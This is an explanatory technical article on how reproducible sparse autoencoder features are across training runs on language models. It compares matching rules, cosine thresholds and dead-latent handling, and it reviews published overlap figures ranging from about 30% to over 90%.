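# How many sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs on language models

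## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and why a second run may learn something else

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the model's internal state at one point, a long vector of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by its internal workings, hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as the colour yellow, a closing bracket or a legal citation.

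Training the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) again on the same data, but from a different random start, produces a partly different set of features. Published figures for the share of features that recur range from about 30% to over 90%. The figures vary partly because the SAEs differ and partly because researchers count recurring features in different ways.

### From an activation to a handful of latents

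A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a vector of 512 numbers in the small open model Pythia-70m and 768 in GPT-2 small. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) start from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions and gives each concept a fixed direction, and this works because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If so, the way to separate the concepts is to describe each activation using a few directions from a large set.

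An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of numbers that are zero or positive, one for each unit of the SAE, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are bias vectors, and σ is the operation that sets most of z to zero. A latent is one unit of the SAE. It consists of a row of E, which determines when the latent fires, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the output. The columns of D form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its copy, and some types of SAE add a penalty for heavy use of latents.

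An SAE needs a constraint to keep z sparse because its width, the number of latents, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 8,192 latents for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m. Without a limit on how many latents may fire, infinitely many combinations of their directions would reproduce the same activation.

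As a toy example, suppose an SAE with four latents takes activations of three numbers, and its encoder rows equal its decoder columns. For a token with activation x = (2, 1, 1), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each row, and σ then determines which results are kept. The last two columns of the table show the outcome under two different rules for σ.

| Latent | Decoder vector | Before σ | Keep the two largest | ReLU with biases of −0.25 |
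|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the output is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.84, 1.12), which differs from x by a squared error of 0.04. If latent 4 also fired, at 0.2, the output would match x exactly, but three latents would be active instead of two. Every SAE involves this trade-off between reducing error and keeping the number of active latents small.

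### The types that studies compare

The oldest design in common use sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and adds to the loss an L1 penalty, a coefficient λ times the sum of all activations. Papers call it the standard, vanilla or baseline SAE. The sum stands in for the number of firing latents, which gradient-based training cannot minimise directly. The table's last column shows the activations that minimise the loss in the toy case with λ = 0.5 and the decoder held fixed. The penalty switches latent 4 off, as intended, but also pulls latents 1 and 3 below their proper strength, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage.

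The Gated SAE is designed to correct shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly its latents fire. One encoder path decides which latents fire, a second estimates how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports that this design needs half as many firing latents as the standard one for comparable reconstruction.

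Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, as in the table's fourth column, where k = 2. The main training loss is then only reconstruction error.

BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens. It keeps the B × k largest values in a batch of B tokens, so one token can use more than k latents and another fewer (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

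In a JumpReLU SAE, every latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes training it with a penalty that pushes the average number of active latents towards a target. Under TopK, a latent can be set to zero because others have higher values, whereas a threshold treats each latent separately. For that reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains an SAE with TopK but then uses it with a JumpReLU that has one threshold for all latents.

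### Sparsity, explained variance and dead latents

The sparsity level is the number of latents that fire on a token. A TopK SAE fixes this number at k, while for other SAEs it is an average over tokens, written L0. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with k = 64, under 1% of the dictionary's latents fire on any given token.

Explained variance measures how good the copy is. Gerasimov and colleagues compute it as

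EV = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. (Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, without subtracting it from 1, and call it normalised error.) The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents score 0.862 at k = 32 and 0.902 at k = 80. More firing latents make for a better copy, so two SAEs with different sparsity levels are not directly comparable on explained variance, or on much else.

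Some latents are dead, which Gao and colleagues define as not having fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced the share to 7%, even in an SAE with 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. The same changes did not always work for Lim and colleagues, who found that after a billion training tokens 0.17% of latents were dead at k = 64 but 69.3% were dead at k = 256. This matters when comparing runs because a dead latent still has a decoder vector and is counted unless someone removes it.

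### Why latent 66 can be the counterpart of latent 1817

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. In the toy case, swapping latents 1 and 3, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves the copy of every activation unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still have weights that look nothing alike, so comparing latents by number is meaningless. In one of their pairs of SAEs, latent 1817 of the first run and latent 66 of the second both fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and their vectors point in almost the same direction. Researchers have to search for such counterparts, and the result depends on the search rule they use.

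Differences in vector length can also be spurious, because halving a latent's activation and doubling its decoder vector leaves the output unchanged. Most training recipes prevent such differences by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. The L1 penalty requires this constraint anyway, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Song and colleagues therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order, length and sign of their vectors.

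Paulo and Belrose also distinguish latents from features. A latent is a part of the SAE, made up of a row and a column of weights, while a feature is the concept that a latent may represent. Two runs can share a feature but never a latent. Many other papers, including those of Rajamanoharan and Gerasimov, call the learned directions themselves features, which causes problems only when someone counts them. Comparing runs directly measures the similarity between vectors. Paulo and Belrose explicitly assume that two similar vectors represent the same concept.

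### What the seed changes

A seed is the number a training program uses to generate its random choices, including the starting weights. If the program also uses the seed to shuffle the training data, runs with different seeds differ in both their starting weights and the order of their data.

In several of the main studies, the runs differ in their random initialisation but not in the order of their training data. Paulo and Belrose trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, Gerasimov and colleagues used the same random sampling of activations in all their runs, and Lim and colleagues also fixed the order. Song and colleagues say that their runs on language models differ in the initialisation seed, but don't specify whether the data order also differs. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes runs easier to match, and they have not tested whether their stable features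 would still recur if the data were reshuffled.

Comparisons between SAEs can also mislead when the SAEs share a seed. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection with good results, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

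Starting weights still matter after billions of tokens, according to Paulo and Belrose, because the loss is non-convex. It has many separate low points, and training settles into one near where it began. They add that TopK may make the result depend even more on the starting weights, since its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the k largest.

The toy case illustrates how two low points can look equally good. Suppose we replace latents 1 and 3 with two new directions in the same plane, (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.8, −0.36, −0.48). For x = (2, 1, 1) they fire at 2.32 and 0.76, and their sum is (2.0, 0.84, 1.12), the same copy as before with the same error, so this token favours neither dictionary. For x = (2, 0.8, −0.6), however, the original SAE gets an exact copy from latents 1 and 4, while the altered one uses both its slots on the new directions and has a squared error of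 1. If the training data contain many tokens of this second sort, training will tend to push both runs towards the original directions. If they contain few, the seed may determine which directions a run learns.

### A list of the model's features, or one useful description

The disagreement over what these differences mean predates most of the measurements. Paulo and Belrose trace the ambitious view to Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of methods that could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and to Chris Olah, who suggested in 2023 that such a list might let people verify that a model will never lie. A list would have to be complete to support a claim that something is absent from a model. But this assumes that the model has one definite set of features and that SAEs can find it. Song and colleagues call this goal a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete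 and made of units that do not break down further.

Paulo and Belrose reject the idea that a model has a definitive list of basic units for an SAE to find. In their best-known comparison, on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both runs, and they conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space. They also argue that it is unclear at what level such a list would stop, because a second SAE trained on the dictionary of a first can split its latents into more specific parts, and a wider SAE may replace one latent with several narrower ones. They prefer to think of feature discovery as dividing a space into categories that can be divided further. An SAE can be useful even if there is no definitive list. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, remark in a footnote that a faithful and interpretable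 decomposition would be worth having even if part of the model's computation did not fit that hypothesis.

Song and colleagues hold that a suitable design and careful training can produce high agreement between runs, though they do not claim that a canonical set exists. They cite mathematical results showing that, under strong conditions, sparse descriptions of the same data must coincide. They also answer those who are content with a useful description, arguing that it becomes much more useful when its parts are stable. An explanation of a model's behaviour that names particular latents is hard to check if those latents do not appear in the next run. They grant that exploratory work can do without stability, and that a perfectly stable feature may still misrepresent what the model computes.

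Gerasimov and colleagues take a position in between. They argue that many of the directions that fail to recur are different choices of axes for the same low-dimensional region, much like the two pairs of directions in the toy case, so the region recurs from run to run even though the individual latents do not. They do not claim that every non-recurring latent arises this way. To the extent that this happens, a count of matched latents understates what two runs have in common, though it is still the right count for anyone who wants to name a single latent.

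## How overlap is measured: matching rules, thresholds and scores

To count the latents that two runs share, researchers must decide how to pick a partner for each latent and how similar the partners must be. In the small example below, the overlap between the same two dictionaries ranges from 25% to 100%, depending on the rule.

### One pair of dictionaries, several scores

Most measures compare decoder vectors. Let aᵢ be the decoder vector of latent i in run A and bⱼ that of latent j in run B, both of length 1, and let n be the number of latents in each run. The cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that two SAEs with four latents each have these cosines:

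| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The quickest way to find partners is to give each latent of run A its nearest neighbour in run B, the latent with the highest cosine. For A1 to A4 those cosines are 0.95, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.20. Their average is the mean max cosine:

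mean max cosine = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ = 2.67 / 4 = 0.67

An overlap needs a threshold θ as well. It is the share of latents whose nearest neighbour reaches θ:

nearest-neighbour overlap = (number of i with maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ ≥ θ) / n

At θ = 0.7, A1, A2 and A3 pass and the overlap is 75%. At 0.8, A3 drops out and the overlap is 50%.

But A1 and A2 have the same nearest neighbour, B1, and the result depends on which run comes first. When the comparison starts from run B, only B1 and B3 have a close neighbour, so the overlap at 0.7 is 50% and the mean max cosine is 0.52. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the scores from the two directions of comparison, which would give 0.60 here.

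One-to-one matching avoids this by using every latent exactly once. The pairing π is the one with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every possibility. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, A3 with B3 and A4 with B4. Pairing A2 with B1 would leave B2 for A1, and those two pairs would total 0.90 instead of 1.25. A4 and B4, with a cosine of 0.12, are paired only because they are left over. Since every latent gets a partner, only a threshold separates counterparts from leftovers. The one-to-one overlap is 50% at a threshold of 0.7 and 25% at 0.8.

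Song and colleagues use no threshold. Their PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient) is the average cosine of the one-to-one pairs, ignoring signs:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |Sᵢπ(i)| = (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.72 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.52

The formula uses only decoder vectors, despite the word "correlation" in its name. In synthetic data, where the true features are known, Song and colleagues use the same formula to compare a learned dictionary with the true one, and call the result GT-MCC. Ignoring signs is lenient because it lets a vector match its exact opposite. Latent activations are never negative, so an SAE could not swap one for the other without changing its output. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

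If A4 is a dead latent, a researcher may prefer to leave it out, and every score rises:

| Measure | All four latents | A4 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean max cosine | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| PW-MCC | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap at 0.7 | 75% | 100% |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap at 0.8 | 50% | 67% |
| One-to-one overlap at 0.7 | 50% | 67% |
| One-to-one overlap at 0.8 | 25% | 33% |

PW-MCC is the average cosine across one-to-one pairs, while overlap is the share of pairs whose cosine reaches a threshold, so the same PW-MCC can occur with very different overlaps. If every pair had a cosine of 0.65, PW-MCC would be 0.65 and the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 would be zero. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the other half 0.32, PW-MCC would still be 0.65, but the overlap would be 50%. The PW-MCC of 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs therefore does not mean that 80%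 of the features recurred.

### The "shared feature" rule

All the scores so far ignore the encoder. Paulo and Belrose start each decoder as the transpose of its encoder, but the two can drift apart in training, so a latent may write in nearly the same direction as its counterpart and yet fire in response to something else. To be conservative, they run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counts as a shared feature only if

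π_dec(i) = π_enc(i), and both cosines are at least 0.7.

In the example, suppose the encoder matching picks the same pairs, with a cosine of 0.90 for A1 and B1 but only 0.60 for A3 and B3. A3's encoder match then falls below the threshold, and the overlap drops from 50% to 25%.

In practice the drop can be much larger. Jedryszek and Crook applied both a decoder-only count and the shared-feature rule to the same SAEs, trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48.3% of latents had a nearest neighbour with decoder similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared features. The shared-feature rule also requires one-to-one matches, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap. Their ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m show a gap in the same direction, with under 10% of latents matching by decoder and under 2% counting as shared features. Decoder-match counts and shared-feature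 counts are therefore hard to compare across papers, even if both use a threshold of 0.7.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. A unit vector at that angle to aᵢ is 0.7 times aᵢ plus about 0.71 times a perpendicular unit vector, so the two vectors share about half (0.7² = 0.49) of their squared length. Replacing a latent's decoder vector with the best multiple of its partner's would therefore lose about half of the latent's contribution, measured in squared length. At a cosine of 0.9, the loss would be 19%.

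A cosine threshold of 0.7 is a lenient test of whether two vectors are the same. A latent exactly halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so nearest-neighbour matching would count both directions as recovered even though the other run has only a blend of them. In the toy SAE with three-number activations, each replaced direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one of its replacements, so all the latents in the original and altered dictionaries match at a threshold of 0.7, but only half match at 0.85.

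A cosine threshold of 0.7 is an extremely strict guard against coincidence, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Jedryszek and Crook give the average absolute cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions as √(2/πd), which is 0.035 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m. Nearest-neighbour matching raises the chance level because it takes the best of many draws. In 768 dimensions, a random cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√768 = 0.036, and the best of 32,768 draws is about 0.15, a little over four standard deviations above zero. The probability that any of the 32,768 would reach 0.7 is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The chance level falls with more dimensions, and is about 0.07 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

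Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly, so unrelated latents can score higher than this. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the decoder vectors, roughly the number of dimensions they fill. For features that almost never recur, it was 59% to 65% of the available dimensions. If the vectors were spread evenly over 60% of 768 dimensions, the best random match would have a cosine of about 0.19 instead of 0.15. A component common to all the vectors would also raise every cosine, and some methods for making runs agree have to guard against this. Paulo and Belrose's poorly matched pairs, for which the encoder and decoder matchings pick different partners, have an average cosine of 0.33. This is about twice the chance level for random directions but far below 0.7.

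Chance affects scores that average cosines more than scores that count matches above a threshold. In 768 dimensions, two dictionaries of random directions would have a mean max cosine of about 0.15, but their overlap at a threshold of 0.7 would be practically zero.

### Where 0.7 came from, and how much depends on it

Gerasimov and colleagues credit the 0.7 threshold to a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, who matched latents between SAEs of different widths. Paulo and Belrose also use 0.7. They plotted the fraction of shared latents against the threshold and present the value as a choice rather than deriving it from a definition of sameness. Later work has mostly adopted the value from earlier papers. Lim and colleagues take it from Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook follow Paulo and Belrose.

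A fixed cut-off is easiest to defend if the cosines fall into two separate groups. Paulo and Belrose found two such groups, which they call hits and misses, in a pair of SAEs on Pythia-160m. A threshold anywhere in the gap between the groups would give a similar count, though some pairs fall in the gap. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, so many of them must fall below 0.7 unless nearly all are just above it.

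Song and colleagues give counts that show how the overlap would move at lower thresholds. They sorted the 16,383 matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m by cosine:

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Share of pairs at or above the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.580–1.000 | 13,640 | 83% |
| 0.336–0.580 | 1,423 | 92% |
| 0.195–0.336 | 975 | 98% |
| 0.113–0.195 | 311 | 99.8% |
| 0.065–0.113 | 34 | 100% |

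Moving the threshold from 0.34 to 0.58 would lower the overlap here by only nine percentage points, because most pairs lie well above both values. The overlap at 0.7 must be below 83%, but it can't be calculated exactly because the counts do not divide the top group any further.

When typical cosines are lower, a threshold can exclude nearly all matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on little data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs differ in training data, not just in seed, but the paper uses Paulo and Belrose's matching rule and counts matches with and without the threshold. For a BatchTopK SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% of latents also had both cosines above 0.7. The average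 decoder cosine was 0.454, so most pairs were not close to the threshold. For a ReLU SAE, the threshold reduced the share of matched latents from 76.2% to 28.4%.

Agreement on a partner is weak evidence by itself, because the best available partner may still be a poor match. In one pair that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, and automatically generated descriptions linked one latent to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions. The fall from 66.6% to 2.2% is therefore not a sign that the 0.7 threshold is too high. However, the threshold excludes many partially similar pairs, and the 2.2% figure alone does not distinguish them from pairs with nothing in common.

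Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE types on GPT-2. A higher threshold left fewer features that recur in nearly every run and more that recur in almost none. At every threshold they tried, the standard ReLU SAE was the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which were almost identical to each other. They also compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, many features recurred for the trained model and few for the random one. These comparisons give the same result at thresholds other than 0.7, but the percentages change with the threshold, as they acknowledge in their limitations.

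### Nearest neighbour or one-to-one

In the worked example, switching from nearest-neighbour to one-to-one matching lowered the overlap at 0.7 from 75% to 50%. In trained SAEs of equal width, the switch makes very little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two rules by intersection over union, the number of latents that both rules match divided by the number that at least one matches. They got 0.978, so the rules disagreed on about 2% of the matched latents. The same ratio is only 2/3 in the worked example, because the dictionary has just four latents and the rules disagree on one of them, A2.

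Paulo and Belrose also found that replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours left their fraction of shared features essentially unchanged. The two rules gave the same cosine for most latents, and differed only where a latent's nearest neighbour was matched to another latent. When they varied the width, sparsity level and length of training, the average cosines under the two rules rose and fell together, and the nearest-neighbour average was only slightly higher.

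The choice then depends mostly on computing time and purpose. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the dictionary's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by about eight. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for one pair of SAEs with 65,536 latents. Nearest-neighbour matching is much faster, which helps when there are dozens of runs to compare. It also suits someone who has found a latent in one run and wants to know whether another run has a similar one. One-to-one matching suits someone who wants to know how much of the whole dictionary is the same. If run A splits a feature into A1 and A2 and run B represents it with B1 alone, A1 and A2 may both closely match B1, but the dictionaries still differ by one latent. Such cases are more common when the two SAEs have different widths, so the rules may not agree as closely in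 those comparisons.

### From two runs to many

With more than two runs, researchers can ask how often each particular latent comes back. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and look for each of its latents in N others, by nearest neighbour at a threshold of 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of latent i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of the N other runs with a decoder vector at cosine ≥ 0.7 to aᵢ) / N

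In the main experiment, N is 95. A feature counts as stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and as unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05, which means a match in at most 4.

The average of p̂ᵢ over all latents of the anchor equals the average nearest-neighbour overlap between the anchor and the other runs. The share of stable features is a stricter measure, since a latent that recurs in 80% of runs counts as 0.8 in the average but as zero in the stable share. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, the average is about 0.75, while 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable, meaning they almost never recur. Each of these figures accurately summarises the same runs, but they give different impressions of how much recurs.

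Lim and colleagues define "stable" less strictly. In their main experiments, they compare an anchor with two other runs and call a latent stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent with one match gets no label. If a latent has an 80% chance of reappearing in any new run, and the runs are independent, it has a 64% chance of being stable by this definition. If it had to match in at least 95% of 95 comparisons, its chance would be about one in 100,000. A fraction of stable features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many runs were compared.

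### Comparing when latents fire and what they change

Matching by decoder vectors requires no text and no run of the language model, which is one reason for its popularity. But a decoder vector only gives the direction that a latent adds, not when the latent adds it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define an activation similarity for two latents with activations h and h′ on the same tokens:

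activation similarity = E[h h′] / √(E[h²] E[h′²])

Here E is the average over tokens. If one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens and another fires at strength 1 on 50 of those tokens and nowhere else, their similarity is 50 / √(100 × 50) = 0.71.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents may add the same direction on entirely different tokens, which gives a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. They may also always fire together but add perpendicular directions, which gives a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. These are constructed extremes and do not show how often real latents behave this way.

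Another measure, causal similarity, compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder vectors after applying that map, so its magnitude could never exceed that of the activation similarity. Two latents with nearly identical decoder vectors would then still have different effects if they fired on different text.

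One check on a vision model suggests that how latents are matched may not change how methods rank. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents across three runs per method on the image model CLIP, first by decoder cosine and then by how strongly each latent fired on each of 50,000 images. All three consistency scores ranked the methods in the same order either way. This result supports the rankings but not the percentages, and it may not hold for language models.

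Suvorikova and colleagues also use optimal transport instead of matching each latent to a single partner. Each latent gets mass in proportion to its average squared activation, and the method moves mass from one run's latents to the other's so that the average dissimilarity between the sending and receiving latents is as small as possible. One latent can send mass to several others, so the method can represent a feature that one run splits and the other keeps whole. In SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories, a latent that fires on "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its mass to a latent in another run, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass. One-to-one matching would pair the two latents without recording their difference in mass.

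Transport also changes how much each latent counts. An ordinary overlap gives the same weight to a latent that fires weakly once in a million tokens and one that fires strongly all the time. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted latents by mass for three larger models at two widths each. The strongest latents, with half of the mass, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between runs, while the weakest, with a tenth of the mass, accounted for 28% to 40%. An unweighted overlap can therefore make two SAEs look less alike than their strongest latents are.

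The transport cost also has drawbacks. It depends on the evaluation text and a smoothing setting, and it doesn't give the percentage of features that recur.

### Which latents belong in the count

Whether dead latents are counted can change an overlap score as much as the choice of threshold can. Lim and colleagues report stable fractions over all latents unless they say otherwise. Most latents in their SAE with k = 256 were dead, so even if every live latent recurred, the stable fraction could not exceed about 31% if no dead latent matched. Jedryszek and Crook report overlap with and without dead latents for their MNIST SAEs, and in one configuration excluding them raises the share of shared features from 12.5% to 22.5%. Unusually, they count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, rather than if it fires at some minimum rate. Differences like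 these can even reverse the ranking of SAE types by apparent overlap.

For two SAEs of the same width, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters least. The threshold matters little when most pairs are either very close or clearly unrelated, but a great deal when typical cosines lie near or below it. Requiring the encoders to agree, dropping dead latents, or counting only features that recur in nearly every run can each change the result by tens of percentage points. Published overlaps are comparable only if these choices match. Rankings of SAE types within one study are more reliable, at least when only the threshold changes.

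## Comparisons of a few training runs: from over 90% to 30%

Early comparisons on GPT-2 suggested that SAEs learn mostly the same features regardless of seed. Paulo and Belrose cite two papers as finding that over 90% of latents recur, much higher than the figures Paulo and Belrose report themselves. Only one of the two papers gives a percentage, and it uses a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose do for counting a latent as recurring.

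### Two early reports on GPT-2

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared seeds as a side check on a new way of training SAEs. In their end-to-end method, the SAE's copy of one layer's activation replaces the original, the remaining layers run on the copy, and the loss measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. For comparison, they trained standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and a mixed type whose loss also measures how much the activations at later layers change. In the main experiments, the SAEs had 46,080 latents and learned from about 410 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

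For each type of SAE, Braun and colleagues took two runs with different seeds and found each decoder vector's nearest neighbour in the other run. The two standard runs had similar features, as did the two mixed runs, but the two purely end-to-end runs had quite different ones. The paper plots the cosine similarities but gives no percentage of shared features, so if "over 90%" refers to this paper, it is a reading of the plot. That figure is also unlikely to hold for the whole dictionary, because only about 26,000 of the standard SAE's latents (56%) were live, and dead latents from two different random starts would rarely match.

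An appendix to the same paper, on robustness to different seeds, plots how much each SAE damages the model's predictions against how many latents fire, for two seeds at a time. The two seeds give nearly the same results, even for the end-to-end SAEs, whose features differ greatly between seeds. Two runs can therefore reach the same loss at the same sparsity with different dictionaries, so the plot does not measure feature overlap, and stable training curves are not evidence of shared features.

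According to the appendix, the seed determines both the starting weights and the text used for training and evaluation. If the feature comparison used seeds in the same way, the standard SAEs learned similar features despite being trained on different text, which is a harder test than changing only the starting weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines how SAEs of different widths relate, but it also compares SAEs of equal width as a reference point. In the equal-width comparisons, 94% of latents had a nearest neighbour in the other SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.7. The paper used ReLU SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, each trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small using 300 million tokens. It does not specify which widths the 94% covers, or whether the SAEs in each pair differed only in their seeds.

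Leask and colleagues based the 0.7 threshold on an experiment in which they added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. Those above 0.7 tended to increase it, because adding them duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. When they repeated the experiment on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the boundary was 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 therefore separates redundant from new latents in one family of GPT-2 SAEs, but the right value for another model could be quite different.

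### 42% on Pythia and 30% on Llama

Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, posted the first version of their paper in January 2025. The final version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 with the same main figures.

The paper's central comparison uses two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. An MLP is the feedforward block in a layer, and the SAEs learn to copy its output. Both runs used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, which is also Pythia's training data, and differed only in their starting weights. The paper does not give k for this pair, but the labels in *sae_overlap*, EleutherAI's public collection of SAEs from the project, suggest k = 32, meaning that about one latent in a thousand fires on each token.

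Under the shared-feature rule, the two runs share 42% of their latents, or about 13,800, which leaves some 19,000 unmatched in each run. In the January version, Paulo and Belrose suggest that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. That estimate counts every unmatched latent as a separate feature, though some may be near variants of a latent in the other run.

The 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131K latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. It is the lowest overlap Paulo and Belrose report, but these SAEs share about 39,000 features, more than the Pythia SAEs, because each dictionary is four times as wide. The Pythia and Llama percentages each come from a single pair of runs, so they don't show how much the overlap varies between pairs.

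Paulo and Belrose write that all their SAEs have 36 latents for each input dimension, but the ratio is about 43 for Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and 32 for Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096. The stated ratio does seem to hold for GPT-2. A GPT-2 SAE released by EleutherAI is labelled "exp36", and its file size of 170 megabytes is consistent with 27,648 latents, which is 36 times 768. For the two main comparisons, the latent counts are a safer description than the stated ratio.

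### Hits and misses

Paulo and Belrose call the two groups of matched pairs in this Pythia comparison hits and misses. When they plotted each pair's encoder cosine against its decoder cosine, both were high for the hits and low for the misses. Among the misses, the two matchings often give a feature different partners.

The hits generally fire in similar contexts. In one pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents fire on percent signs. In a pair with a cosine of 0.44, one latent's automatically generated description is about abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and its partner's is "punctuation marks". Paulo and Belrose picked their low-cosine examples so that one latent had a good description and the other a poor one, which makes the contrast sharper than in a typical miss. Many misses still have clear meanings.

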